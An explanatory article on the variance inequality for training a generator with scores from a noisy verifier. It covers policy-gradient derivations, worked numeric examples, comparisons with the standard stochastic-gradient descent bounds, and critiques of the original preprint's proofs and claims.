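# The variance inequality: how clean a verifier must be to improve the generator it scores

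## What are a generator, a verifier and an updater?

The variance inequality is a mathematical condition on training an AI system with scores from an imperfect checker. The system's outputs vary at random, and so do the checker's mistakes. The condition limits how much of this combined noise a training step can have and still improve the system on average. Przemyslaw Chojecki stated it in December 2025 in a preprint (a paper released before peer review). It is part of a wider framework that splits a self-improving system into a generator that produces outputs, a verifier that scores them, and an updater that uses the scored outputs to change the generator.

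Suppose a language model writes short programs. It builds each program from tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and picks each token at random according to probabilities it computes. A test suite runs the program and returns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A training rule then adjusts the model so that programs like the passing ones become more likely. The model is the generator, the test suite is the verifier, and the training rule is the updater. Training on the results of an automatic checker is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

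Each program has two scores. The verifier score, V, is the 1 or 0 that the test suite returns. The true score, S, records whether the program does what the engineers wanted. A program that crashes on an empty input has a true score of 0, but its verifier score is 1 if no test in the suite uses an empty input. Training uses V, but the engineers care about the generator's capability, F, which is its average true score over the tasks and the outputs it would produce for them.

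### Parameters, gradients and steps

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them. Each setting of the parameters gives a value of F, which can be pictured as the height of a landscape with each setting as a position. The true gradient, g*, points in the direction in which F rises fastest from the current position, and its length is the steepness of that rise. The step size, η, sets how far one update moves the parameters for a given gradient.

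The gradient describes the slope only at the starting point. Curvature is the change in slope as you move away from that point, and the curvature bound, L, limits how much the gradient can change per unit of distance. When L is large, a direction that led uphill at the start may soon stop doing so, which makes long steps risky.

Nobody can compute g* exactly for a language model, because that would require averaging over every program the model might write. The updater instead estimates it from a batch of samples. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the usual definition of an unbiased estimate, which is that its average over all the batches the current generator could produce equals the true gradient. The estimate from any single batch can still be wrong. Variance measures how much the estimate varies from batch to batch. Bias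 is the error that remains after averaging over batches, and a bigger batch does not remove it.

A verifier can add both variance and bias. A human rater who gives the same program 7 out of 10 on Monday and 6 on Tuesday adds variance. The test suite without an empty-input test adds bias, because it passes the same faulty programs every time. *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) points out that the core of a formal proof checker always returns the same verdict on a fixed proof script, so the scoring itself has no randomness, setting aside timeouts and other practical problems. But a repeatable verdict can still be wrong, as it is when the test suite passes a faulty program.

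### The policy-gradient update

Write x for a task, y for an output, and π(y|x) for the probability that the generator produces y when given x. For a language model this is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens, as Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out. The policy-gradient update is

update = average over x and y of V(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)

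new parameters = old parameters + η · update

The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the generator's parameters, so ∇ log π(y|x) points in the direction in parameter space that most increases the log probability of output y. The verifier score V multiplies this gradient. A program with score 1 contributes its full gradient to the update, one with score 0 contributes nothing, and one with a negative score contributes its gradient in reverse. Because the average is over the generator's own outputs, sampling a batch of them is enough to estimate it.

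The formula comes from differentiating the average verifier score. For a given task, that score is the sum over all outputs of π(y|x) · V(x, y). Only π depends on the generator's parameters, so the gradient is the sum of V · ∇π. Since ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, this sum is the average of V · ∇ log π over the generator's own outputs. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimization, calls this step the log-derivative trick. The formula doesn't require differentiating the verifier, so a test suite, a proof checker or a person can supply V as a number.

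That derivation has two implicit conditions. First, the update follows the gradient of the average *verifier* score, which matches g* only to the extent that V can substitute for S. Second, V must stay fixed while the parameters change. If one model both generates and verifies, each step also changes the verifier, and the formula omits that change.

The method is older than language models. Ronald Williams introduced it as REINFORCE. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the name as an acronym for the method's three factors: a nonnegative factor (the step size), an "offset reinforcement" (the score minus a reference value), and a "characteristic eligibility" (the gradient of the log-probability).

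Consider a toy version of the running case with one task and two programs the generator can write, one correct and one wrong. The generator has a single parameter θ and writes the correct program with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), currently 0.2. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p = 0.8 for the correct program and −p = −0.2 for the wrong one. With a perfect verifier, which scores the correct program 1 and the wrong one 0, the formula gives an average update of 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.2) × 0 = 0.16, which equals the slope of p with respect to θ at that point.

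A single sample, however, yields 0.8 one time in five and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.32, twice the 0.16 being estimated. Averaging 64 independent samples reduces the standard deviation to 0.04. All of this variation comes from sampling outputs, because the verifier in the example makes no mistakes. High variance is the standard complaint about REINFORCE, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) attributes the algorithm's slow learning to it.

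The toy example also shows how curvature affects a long step. At p = 0.8 the slope is again 0.16, so a step size of 20 would move θ by 3.2. A straight line with that slope would give an impossible pass rate of 1.31. The actual curve flattens, so the pass rate only rises to 0.99.

### A verifier that gives every output the same score

If we replace the test suite with one that passes everything, the average update in the toy case becomes 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0. The same happens with any constant score. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. That gradient equals the average of ∇ log π, and multiplying it by a constant score still gives zero.

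Chojecki states as a corollary that if the verifier gives the same score to all outputs on all tasks, the expected update is zero, so capability does not systematically improve. The same reasoning extends beyond his corollary to a verifier that scores easy tasks high and hard tasks low but gives every answer to a given task the same score. The expected update is still zero because the average of ∇ log π is zero for each task separately. The expected update therefore depends only on how scores differ between outputs for the same task.

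Individual updates still change θ even when they average zero. If both programs score 1, one sample moves θ up by 0.8 or down by 0.2 (times the step size), so the generator changes at random. OpenAI notes more generally that terms with zero mean add noise to a finite sample without adding signal.

That fact has a useful side. If adding a constant to every score leaves the average update alone, so does subtracting one, and a well-chosen constant can cancel much of the scatter. Practitioners call it a baseline. The toy case at p = 0.2 gives these figures:

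| Score for the correct program | Score for the wrong program | Average update | Standard deviation, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |

The second row subtracts the generator's average score, 0.2, which is the usual choice. The third row subtracts 0.8, which removes the scatter altogether. This is a counterexample to the claim in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) that the average score is the baseline that minimizes variance. No baseline removes all the scatter for a generator with billions of parameters and endless possible outputs, and the average score is a sensible choice in practice. But the table shows that sampling noise depends partly on the updater, since changing what the training rule subtracts can change the noise even when the generator and checker stay the same.

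In language-model training, the baseline is often the average score of a group of outputs for the same task. If eight programs for one task all pass, or all fail, each score equals the average and the task contributes nothing to the update. The average also includes the score of the program being compared with it. Han and Hu show that this multiplies the expected update by a fixed factor, 7/8 for a group of eight, which a slightly larger step size offsets.

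Adding a constant to every score does change the average update in training runs that cap probability ratios. Large runs often sample from one copy of the model and train another whose probabilities differ slightly. Engineers correct for the mismatch by weighting each output by the ratio of the two probabilities, and they commonly cap extreme ratios because these make the estimate unstable. The constant-verifier result therefore applies to the plain formula. In a run with capped ratios, a checker that passes everything could push the generator steadily in some arbitrary direction.

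### The loop and its self-improvement coefficient

So far this is standard reinforcement learning. Chojecki proposes treating generate, verify and update as one loop that covers much more. In the preprint's general formulation, the verifier turns scores into weights on a batch of outputs. The updater then looks for parameters that make the heavily weighted outputs more probable, with a penalty for moving away from the old parameters.

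A shorter companion paper, *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025), lists what can fill each role. The generator may produce answers to prompts, moves in a game or proposed changes to its own weights. The verifier may be human feedback, a theorem prover or a second network trained to spot fakes. The updater may take a gradient step, discard the failures or edit a prompt. In self-play, for instance, a system plays games against copies of itself, the rules determine who won, and training reinforces the winning moves.

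The framework measures progress on a battery, a fixed collection of tasks with scoring rules. Chojecki borrowed the idea from psychological testing and worked out its mathematics in *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* (2025). He uses the battery score to define a self-improvement coefficient, κ, the rate at which capability rises with the resources used. If a system scores 0.40 on a battery, uses one billion tokens to train itself and then scores 0.46, its average κ is 0.06 per billion tokens. A κ near zero means the system has plateaued, and a negative κ means it is getting worse.

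The coefficient κ first appeared in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, November 2025), which grades AI systems by autonomy. The resources it counts include computing time, payments for outside services and human operators' time, all converted to one unit. To estimate κ, Chojecki proposes taking the slope between successive checkpoints and reporting the median. To reach the grade he calls "self-improving AI", a system must, among other requirements, keep its κ above zero for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain.

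Dividing by resources separates efficiency from the amount of resources used. A laboratory that doubles its machines may double the gain per day while κ stays the same. However, *The Geometry of Benchmarks* defines κ as a rate over time. The sign of κ is the same under either definition as long as the system keeps using resources. The variance inequality concerns only this sign, giving a condition under which a single step has a positive expected gain. Chojecki derives the condition mathematically. He reports no experiments in the preprint and states in the companion paper that he generated and analysed no datasets.

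### Any smooth update as a policy gradient

Many training rules have no obvious verifier. To justify the claim that the loop is general, Chojecki proves a representation theorem. It shows that, under a regularity condition, any smooth rule for updating the parameters equals, on average, the policy-gradient update for *some* score.

The proof constructs the score. Let v be the direction in which the rule moves the parameters, and let s be ∇ log π(y|x). (Statisticians call s the score function, which is unrelated to a verifier's score.) Let G be the Fisher information matrix, the average of ssᵀ, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction in parameter space. Define a = G⁻¹v and give each output the score V = a · s. The average of Vs is then Ga, which equals v.

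In the toy case, G is the average of s², or 0.16. If v is the true gradient, also 0.16, then a = 1 and the constructed scores are 0.8 for the correct program and −0.2 for the wrong one. These are the pass/fail verdicts minus the average verdict, as in the second row of the table, so the theorem recovers a sensible checker here.

The construction also yields scores when there is no checker. Consider a rule that ignores the programs and shrinks θ towards zero by a tenth of its value at each step. At p = 0.2, the construction gives the correct program a score of about 0.69 and the wrong one about −0.17. At p = 0.8, the two scores are swapped, so the implied "verifier" reverses its ranking between these two values of p. The theorem shows that such scores can always be written down, not that every self-improving system contains a component that evaluates its outputs.

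The update also doesn't determine the score, because adding any constant to the score leaves the average update unchanged, as the first three rows of the table show. The constructed V is therefore not unique, although Chojecki's commentary calls it that. It does have the smallest mean square of all the scores that produce the same average update.

The regularity condition requires G to be invertible, which means that every direction in parameter space must change some output probability. Neural networks often violate this condition because they have redundant parameters that can change together without changing any output. This does little harm to the argument, because moving in such a direction doesn't change F either.

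The more important gap for the variance inequality is that the theorem fixes only the average of the update. Scores with the same average can differ widely in scatter, from 0.32 to zero in the toy case, so rewriting a training rule as a policy gradient does not show how noisy the rule is. The noise depends on the outputs sampled and the checker that scored them.

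## What does the variance inequality say, and how is it derived?

To compare the noise in an update with its useful part, Chojecki splits the update into four terms. Write ĝ for the update that a single batch produces, so that training moves the parameters by ηĝ. Then

ĝ = ρg* + ξ_G + ξ_V + b

The first term, ρg*, is the useful part of the update. It is the true gradient, g*, multiplied by the alignment coefficient, ρ. The generation noise, ξ_G, comes from the random sampling of tasks and outputs in the batch. The verification noise, ξ_V, comes from random errors in scoring them. The bias, b, is the part of the average update that no multiple of g* accounts for.

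The toy case with two programs shows how ρ can fall below 1. Suppose the machine that runs the tests reports the wrong verdict at random one time in ten. The correct program then scores 0.9 on average and the wrong one 0.1. At p = 0.2 the average update is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.8 × (−0.2) × 0.1 = 0.128. That is 0.8 times the true slope of 0.16, so ρ = 0.8 and the bias is zero.

The noise variances σ_G² and σ_V² are the average squared lengths of ξ_G and ξ_V, which add up the variance over all the parameters. Dividing the squared length of the true gradient by each gives the two signal-to-noise ratios:

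SNR(G) = ‖g*‖² / σ_G²

SNR(V) = ‖g*‖² / σ_V²

### The derivation

If F is twice differentiable, Taylor's theorem gives the change in capability from one step:

ΔF = η g* · ĝ + (η²/2) ĝᵀHĝ

The first term is how much F would increase if it were linear, and the second corrects for curvature. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of F, evaluated at some point between the old and new parameters.

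The smoothness assumption enters here. The landscape may curve upward or downward, but in no direction faster than L, so ĝᵀHĝ lies between −L‖ĝ‖² and +L‖ĝ‖². The lower end is the worst case for a system trying to climb:

ΔF ≥ η g* · ĝ − (η²L/2)‖ĝ‖²

Chojecki's printed proof has a slip at this line. He cites the upper bound, which limits how much F can rise, but subtracts the term as if he had cited the lower bound. He also writes "≈" where a guarantee needs "≥". Both are easy to fix with the two-sided bound, which Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019) prove in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* and apply to policy-gradient updates. With that bound, the line above holds exactly, and the theorem no longer needs η to be small enough for the expansion to be accurate, but L must be valid over the whole distance that the step might cover.

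The next step is to average over batches. Both noises have zero mean, so they drop out of the first term:

average of g* · ĝ = ρ‖g*‖² + g* · b

Chojecki also requires the noises to be uncorrelated with g*, but this condition is redundant because g* is a fixed vector given the current parameters.

Squaring ĝ produces more terms. The average of ‖ĝ‖² contains ρ²‖g*‖², the two variances, a cross term between the two noises, and several terms in b. The cross term vanishes if the two noises are uncorrelated with each other. The terms in b vanish if the bias is negligible, which is the last assumption. What remains is

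average of ΔF ≥ ηρ‖g*‖² − (η²L/2)(ρ²‖g*‖² + σ_G² + σ_V²)

The right-hand side is the guaranteed gain. It is positive when

ρ‖g*‖² > (ηL/2)(ρ²‖g*‖² + σ_G² + σ_V²)

and dividing by ‖g*‖² gives the variance inequality, Theorem 4.1 of the preprint:

ρ > (ηL/2)(ρ² + 1/SNR(G) + 1/SNR(V))

Moving the noise to one side gives an equivalent form that is easier to use:

(σ_G² + σ_V²) / ‖g*‖² < 2ρ/(ηL) − ρ²

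The right-hand side here is the noise allowance, the total noise that the inequality tolerates at a given step size.

Some of the assumptions are much stronger than others. The assumption that the noises are uncorrelated is very weak, because one can define them so that it holds. Suppose the same batch of outputs is scored many times. The average update across these rescorings depends only on the outputs, and its variation from batch to batch is the generation noise. The variation between rescorings of one batch is the verification noise. Both noises then have zero mean and are uncorrelated with each other.

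A mistake that recurs at every rescoring, such as passing a program that crashes on an empty input, then doesn't count as verification noise. It can shift the average update instead, changing ρ or b. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption about bias. Chojecki asks for b to be small compared with g*, but it should be compared with ρg*. If ρ is 0.05, a bias one tenth as long as g* and pointing the opposite way turns the average update downhill.

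### A worked example

The table shows the guaranteed gain for two verifiers and two step sizes, with a squared gradient of 1, L = 10, ρ = 0.8 and generation noise σ_G² = 5.

| Step size η | Verification noise σ_V² | Slope term | Curvature penalty | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.01600 | 0.01528 | +0.00072 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.01600 | 0.02128 | −0.00528 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.00800 | 0.00532 | +0.00268 |

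At η = 0.02 the noise allowance is 2 × 0.8/0.2 − 0.64 = 7.36. The total noise is 7 with the first verifier, just within the allowance, and 10 with the second, which exceeds it. Halving the step size halves the slope term but quarters the penalty, so the allowance rises to 15.36.

Some step size always works if ρ is positive, the noise is finite and the other assumptions hold. Chojecki records this as a corollary, with the upper limit

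η_max = 2ρ‖g*‖² / (L(ρ²‖g*‖² + σ_G² + σ_V²))

For the two verifiers in the table, the step-size limits are about 0.021 and 0.015. The guaranteed gain is largest at half the limit. For the cleaner verifier, this is a gain of 0.0042 at η ≈ 0.0105, almost six times what the first row guarantees. For the noisier verifier, the largest guaranteed gain is 0.0030. So if the engineers tune the step size, raising σ_V² from 2 to 5 reduces the guaranteed gain per step by 28%, which slows training but doesn't make improvement impossible.

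Chojecki remarks that extreme noise in generation or verification "cannot be compensated by the other". This holds for the theorem's guarantee at a fixed step size. But a smaller step can accommodate any finite amount of noise, though training then needs more steps, each with a fresh batch of outputs and scores.

The guarantee also applies to the average over batches, so individual updates can still do harm. If the generator had a single parameter and the noise followed a bell curve, 38% of the updates in the first row of the table would point in the direction that lowers performance. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli derive a stricter guarantee, that a given update improves performance with a chosen probability. For an unbiased update and a probability of 95%, their simplest version requires a batch large enough that the variance of the update is at most a twentieth of its squared length. With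 a smaller batch, their bound does not guarantee a gain at any step size.

### Why failing the inequality proves little

L is the largest curvature anywhere along the step, in any direction. The derivation assumes that the landscape curves downward at that rate in the direction of every update. Real landscapes often curve downward less than this, so performance can rise even when the inequality fails.

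The toy case is an extreme example. With a perfect verifier and one sample per update, θ rises by 0.8η when the generator writes the correct program and otherwise stays the same, so an update can never lower the pass rate, however large the step. But the curvature of the pass-rate curve peaks at about 0.096, so the inequality holds only for step sizes below about 4.2. At η = 10, the "guaranteed gain" is −0.36, which is impossible because the pass rate starts at 0.2, and the true average gain is +0.16.

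In that example, one can read L off the curve. For a large language model, L has to come from a general formula or from a local estimate, which carries no guarantee. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli give a general formula. For a task with a single decision and scores between 0 and 1, their L is the sum of two worst-case averages, one of the squared length of ∇ log π and one of the size of the second derivative of log π. Each average is at most 0.25 in the toy case, so L = 0.5. This is five times the true maximum and reduces the largest permitted step from 4.2 to 0.8.

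The inequality is exact when the landscape is a dome that curves downward at rate L in every direction. On this dome, performance falls on average whenever the noise exceeds the allowance. Deriving a sharper bound therefore requires knowing more about the landscape than L.

Chojecki labels the theorem a sufficient condition, but parts of his commentary treat it as a necessary one. He writes that when the inequality fails, training "cannot reliably climb the gradient" of the battery score, and he tells practitioners that the inequality explains exactly why their reinforcement learning plateaus. But training can still improve when a sufficient condition fails, so the failure does not show that noise caused a plateau. An engineer would need separate evidence, such as progress resuming with a larger batch or a smaller step size.

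### The standard descent bound

Most of the theorem is textbook material. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, prove the same bound for stochastic gradient methods in general, meaning any method that follows noisy estimates of a gradient. They minimize a loss instead of maximizing capability, so their signs are reversed. Their assumptions are:

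- The component of the average update along the true gradient is at least μ times the gradient's length.
- The average update is at most μ_G times as long as the true gradient.
- The variance of the update is at most a constant M plus a multiple of the squared gradient.

Their bound becomes Chojecki's term for term if we set μ and μ_G to ρ, M to σ_G² + σ_V², and the multiple in the last assumption to zero.

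Their analysis also shows a problem with fixed step sizes. Near an optimum the true gradient shrinks while the noise may not, so after some point the bound no longer guarantees progress. If the gradient in the worked example were half as long and everything else stayed the same, including the generator and verifier noise, the guaranteed gain with the cleaner verifier would drop from +0.00072 to about −0.0103, and improvement would no longer be guaranteed.

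The bound had reached the training of language models before Chojecki's preprint. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, use it to study which training problems are worth sampling from. For an unbiased update with a step size and curvature bound of 1, they state

average gain ≥ ½‖g*‖² (1 − 1/SNR)

This is the variance inequality's lower bound with ρ = 1, ηL = 1 and a single noise term, and it guarantees improvement when the SNR exceeds 1. The preprint carries a notice that its authors are investigating an unspecified problem in it, but this bound follows directly from the descent bound, and they present it as a consequence of the standard analysis.

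Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, account for the bias that Chojecki sets aside. They write the update as the true gradient plus a bias plus zero-mean noise, and derive a descent bound that keeps all three. In their bound, the penalty for noise is proportional to the square of the step size, while the gain and the penalty for bias are both proportional to the step size itself. Smaller steps therefore reduce the harm from noise relative to the gain, but not the harm from bias.

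Chojecki's contribution is to divide the noise between generator and verifier, which is useful because the remedies differ. Engineers can reduce verification noise by scoring each output several times, and generation noise by sampling more outputs or using a better baseline.

But each noise depends on more than one component. In his analysis of multiple judges, Chojecki considers a verifier whose score is the true score plus a random error of variance τ². The verification noise is then τ² times the average squared length of ∇ log π, divided by the batch size, and that average depends on the generator. For example, the unreliable test machine's scores have a variance of 0.09 for both programs, so the pass rate doesn't affect its reliability. But with one sample per update, the verification noise is 0.0144 when the pass rate is 0.2 and 0.0225 when it is 0.5.

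The generation noise also depends on the verifier, and a worse verifier can reduce it. At p = 0.2, the generation noise is 0.1024 with a perfect verifier and 0.0876 with the unreliable machine. With the unreliable machine, the average update from the correct program falls from 0.8 to 0.72, while the average update from the wrong program falls only from 0 to −0.02, so the two averages are closer together.

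### What ρ and the SNRs measure

Chojecki introduces ρ as a number between −1 and 1 that measures the correlation between the verifier's scores and the true scores. In the derivation, however, ρ is the factor by which the average update stretches or shrinks the true gradient, which is a different quantity. For the unreliable test machine at p = 0.2, the factor is 0.8 and the correlation is 0.73. If the machine reported 10 for a pass instead of 1, the correlation would stay at 0.73 but the factor would become 8, outside the range stated for ρ.

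The confusion affects one of his conclusions, that improving ρ widens the range of safe step sizes. This is true when the noise is large compared with ρ²‖g*‖², as in the worked example. But without noise the step-size limit is 2/(ρL), and raising ρ from 0.8 to 1 lowers it from 0.25 to 0.20 because a larger ρ makes each step longer.

He also interprets the theorem geometrically, using what he calls the Fisher angle. This is the angle between the average update and the true gradient, measured using the Fisher information matrix. A small angle should mean that the verifier steers the generator well. But the theorem assumes that the bias is negligible, which makes the average update exactly ρg*, a multiple of the true gradient. In any geometry, the angle is then 0° if ρ is positive and 180° if ρ is negative, so it gives no information beyond the sign of ρ.

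A small change of definition would give the angle something to measure. Let ρg* be the projection of the average update onto the true gradient, and let b be the part at right angles to it. The bias then makes no contribution to the slope term and adds ‖b‖² to the curvature penalty:

ρ‖g*‖² > (ηL/2)(ρ²‖g*‖² + ‖b‖² + σ_G² + σ_V²)

This version doesn't require negligible bias. For the cleaner verifier in the worked example, a sideways bias of length 0.3 would add only 0.09 to the 7.64 inside the brackets. Errors that push against the true gradient would lower ρ, possibly below zero, in which case no step size satisfies the inequality.

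The signal-to-noise ratios also depend on the units of the scores. Multiplying every verifier score by 10 and dividing the step size by 10 leaves training unchanged. But the noise variances grow a hundredfold, while g*, which depends only on the true scores, stays the same. In the first row of the worked example, SNR(G) falls from 0.2 to 0.002 and SNR(V) from 0.5 to 0.005. The inequality as a whole gives the same answer because ρ and η also change, but a single SNR means very little without the scale of the scores.

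Zhang and colleagues avoid this by comparing the noise with the squared length of the average update instead of the true gradient. Multiplying the scores changes both by the same factor. Writing SNR′ for ratios defined in this way, the variance inequality becomes

1 > (ηρL/2)(1 + 1/SNR′(G) + 1/SNR′(V))

Here ρ appears only multiplied by η, as part of an effective step size. The revised ratio also has a weakness when the bias is large, because a verifier that consistently rewards the wrong outputs produces a strong average update in a harmful direction, and so a high SNR′.

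Under either definition, rescaling the scores changes both ratios by the same factor or leaves both unchanged, so the ratio of verification noise to generation noise doesn't depend on the units of the scores.

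## When must the verifier be less noisy than the generator?

The inequality contains only the sum of the two noise variances, so swapping them changes nothing. Chojecki acknowledges this later in his preprint, where he calls the condition "symmetric in the two SNRs". His introduction still advises practitioners to "strengthen the verifier, not the generator", for a practical reason. He argues that generators are random by nature, so engineers can usually reduce noise in the scoring more easily than in the sampling.

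Whether the verifier must be less noisy than the generator depends on how much total noise a step can tolerate and how much of that amount comes from the generator.

### Dividing the noise allowance

With the squared length of the true gradient set to 1, as in the worked example, the total noise must stay below the noise allowance, A = 2ρ/(ηL) − ρ². The generator's noise leaves A − σ_G² for the verifier. This remainder is larger than σ_G² itself only if σ_G² is below half the allowance, which gives three cases:

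- If σ_G² is below A/2, the verifier may be noisier than the generator.
- If σ_G² is at least A/2 but below A, the verifier must be the cleaner of the two.
- If σ_G² is A or more, even a perfect verifier is not enough at that step size.

"Must" here refers only to what the guarantee requires. The table applies the three cases to the worked example, with ρ = 0.8 and L = 10.

| Step size η | Allowance A | Generation noise σ_G² | Verification noise must be below | Verdict |
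|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7.36 | 2 | 5.36 | verifier may be noisier |
| 0.02 | 7.36 | 5 | 2.36 | verifier must be cleaner |
| 0.02 | 7.36 | 8 | – | no verifier suffices |
| 0.01 | 15.36 | 8 | 7.36 | verifier must be cleaner |
| 0.005 | 31.36 | 8 | 23.36 | verifier may be noisier |

The inequality can hold even when SNR(V) is below SNR(G). In the first row of the table, generation noise is 2 and verification noise is 5, so SNR(V) is 0.2 and SNR(G) is 0.5, but the total noise of 7 is within the allowance. Chojecki sometimes treats the comparison between the two SNRs as if it determined whether the inequality holds. In a remark on low-quality AI output, he gives an SNR(V) at or below SNR(G) as an example of why it might fail. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, he merges the two noises into a single term, so the comparison can't be made.

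His Corollary 4.3, "Verifier SNR dominance", has a misleading name for the same reason. Under the corollary, if the generator's noise alone fits within the allowance, improvement is guaranteed when SNR(V) exceeds the finite threshold 1/(A − σ_G²). In the second row of the table, this threshold is 0.42, about twice the generator's SNR of 0.2, so the verifier must have a higher SNR than the generator. In the first row it is 0.19, well below the generator's 0.5. By symmetry, the corollary also holds with the generator and verifier exchanged.

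The proof of the corollary has a small gap. Chojecki calculates the threshold from a minimum value of ρ and assumes that a higher ρ can only help, but a higher ρ also lengthens the step, which can overshoot when there is little noise. Requiring ηL to be at most 1 closes the gap for any ρ up to 1. The worked example meets this condition, since its ηL is at most 0.2.

### Smaller steps make room for a noisier verifier

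The last three rows of the table describe the same generator at three step sizes. As the step size η shrinks, A grows without limit, so A/2 always exceeds σ_G² once η is small enough. For generation noise of 5, the verifier can be noisier than the generator at step sizes below about 0.015. It must be less noisy between 0.015 and 0.028, and above 0.028 no verifier suffices.

Chojecki's step-size limit (Corollary 4.6) therefore implies that when ρ is positive and the bias is negligible, noise that averages to zero affects how fast the generator can improve, but not whether it can. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) similarly predicts that when a verifier accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones, its noise changes the speed of learning but not the final result.

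A theorem in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* extends the argument from one step to a whole run for a bowl-shaped loss. With a fixed step size, the guaranteed distance from the best achievable loss shrinks to a floor proportional to the step size times the noise variance. If the steps instead shrink in proportion to 1/k, where k counts the updates, the expected distance goes to zero.

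When noise causes training to plateau on a bowl-shaped loss, an engineer can halve the floor by halving either the total noise, perhaps with a better verifier, or the step size. Each halving of the step size roughly doubles the number of updates needed to reach the new floor. Language models don't have bowl-shaped losses, but a smaller step size is still easy to try before building a new verifier.

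### What a cleaner verifier adds

To see what the verifier's noise costs in speed, suppose the engineers always choose the best step size, which is half the limit. Then

best guaranteed gain = ρ² / (2L(ρ² + σ_G² + σ_V²))

With both noises at 5, this is 0.0030. A perfect verifier would raise it to 0.0057, and so would removing all the generation noise while keeping the verifier as it is.

Replacing the verifier with a perfect one multiplies the best gain by 1 + σ_V²/(ρ² + σ_G²). If the verifier is already as clean as the generator, this factor is less than 2. If generation noise is 50 and verification noise is 5, the improvement is only 10%. This weakens Chojecki's practical argument, because the more the generator's noise dominates, the less a cleaner verifier helps, however easy it is to build.

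The advice makes more sense when scoring is cheap. A new output with its own score reduces both noises, while scoring an existing output again reduces only the verification noise. Suppose an output costs c_G, a score costs c_V, and errors are independent from one scoring to the next. For a fixed budget, the total noise is smallest when engineers score each output about

m = √(σ_V² c_G / (σ_G² c_V))

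times, where the two variances are those for a single score per output. If the noises are equal and an output costs nine times as much as a score, three scores per output is best. If outputs and scores cost the same, one score is enough and the rest of the money should go on more outputs.

### The gradient noise scale

Researchers had been measuring the total noise in training updates for years before Chojecki's preprint. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, defined the gradient noise scale. In its simple form, this is the variance of the gradient from one training example divided by the squared length of the true gradient. For a batch of B examples and the best step size, they derived

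best gain = noise-free gain / (1 + noise scale/B)

The best guaranteed gain above has the same form. Dividing its numerator and denominator by ρ² turns it into 1/(2L) over 1 + (σ_G² + σ_V²)/ρ², where both variances are inversely proportional to the batch size. The noise scale is therefore the batch size times (σ_G² + σ_V²)/ρ². If the batch in the worked example holds 64 outputs and both variances are 5, the noise scale is 64 × 10/0.64 = 1,000. A perfect verifier would reduce it to 500, so the engineers could get the same best guaranteed gain from a batch of 32.

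The 2018 derivation relies on "many unfounded assumptions", including that the loss is well described by its slope and curvature at the current point, so the paper tests it on tasks ranging from image recognition to video games. The noise scale usually predicted the largest batch size worth using to within an order of magnitude, for batch sizes ranging from 20 for a small image model to more than 10 million for agents playing Dota 2. The noise scale also tended to grow during training, so a step size and a verifier that are adequate at the start may not be adequate later.

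Noise also dominates in the training of language models. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with eight answers per problem. If an update is mostly noise, its length should be inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. They found almost exactly this between 64 and 1,024 problems per update. The length fell more slowly at the largest batches, where going from 2,048 to 4,096 problems multiplied it by 0.82 instead of the 0.71 expected from pure noise. When they doubled the batch without increasing the step size, the model needed 67% more samples to reach the same score.

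A large noise scale can come from the generator or the verifier. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), whose baseline is the average score of a group of attempts, to train controllers for a simulated pendulum and a simulated running robot. As they lengthened the tasks from 5 to 200 actions, the noise scale rose from 13 to 533 for the pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for the robot. The simulator computes the reward exactly, so all of this noise came from the generator and a better verifier could not have reduced it.

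The experiments also point to changing the updater as an alternative to strengthening the verifier or the generator. A critic is a second network that predicts the eventual score from a partial attempt, which lets the updater assign credit to individual actions. In the robot task, critics usually lowered the noise scale, but their prediction errors biased the average update away from the true gradient, and a larger batch can't correct that bias.

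The trade was worthwhile when attempts were scarce. In a test on command-line tasks, a language model trained with a critic and 128 attempts per update matched one trained by GRPO with 512, in about a quarter of the computing time. At 2,048 attempts, the methods tied. Wei and colleagues ran each of these language-model settings only once, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

### From gradient noise to score errors

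Engineers rarely measure σ_G² and σ_V², but they can estimate how often a generator succeeds and how much a verifier's scores vary. With a few assumptions, these estimates are enough to tell which is noisier.

Take again a verifier whose score is the true score plus a random error with variance τ², and let the updater subtract the task's average score, b. With s standing for ∇ log π(y|x), the two noises before averaging over the batch are

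- verification noise: τ² × average of ‖s‖²
- generation noise: average of (S − b)²‖s‖², minus ‖g*‖²

If the length of s is unrelated to the true score, the average in the second line is the variance of the true scores times the average of ‖s‖². The subtracted ‖g*‖² is negligible when the noise scale is in the hundreds or thousands. The average of ‖s‖² then cancels from the comparison, so the verifier is less noisy than the generator roughly when its error variance is below the variance of the true scores.

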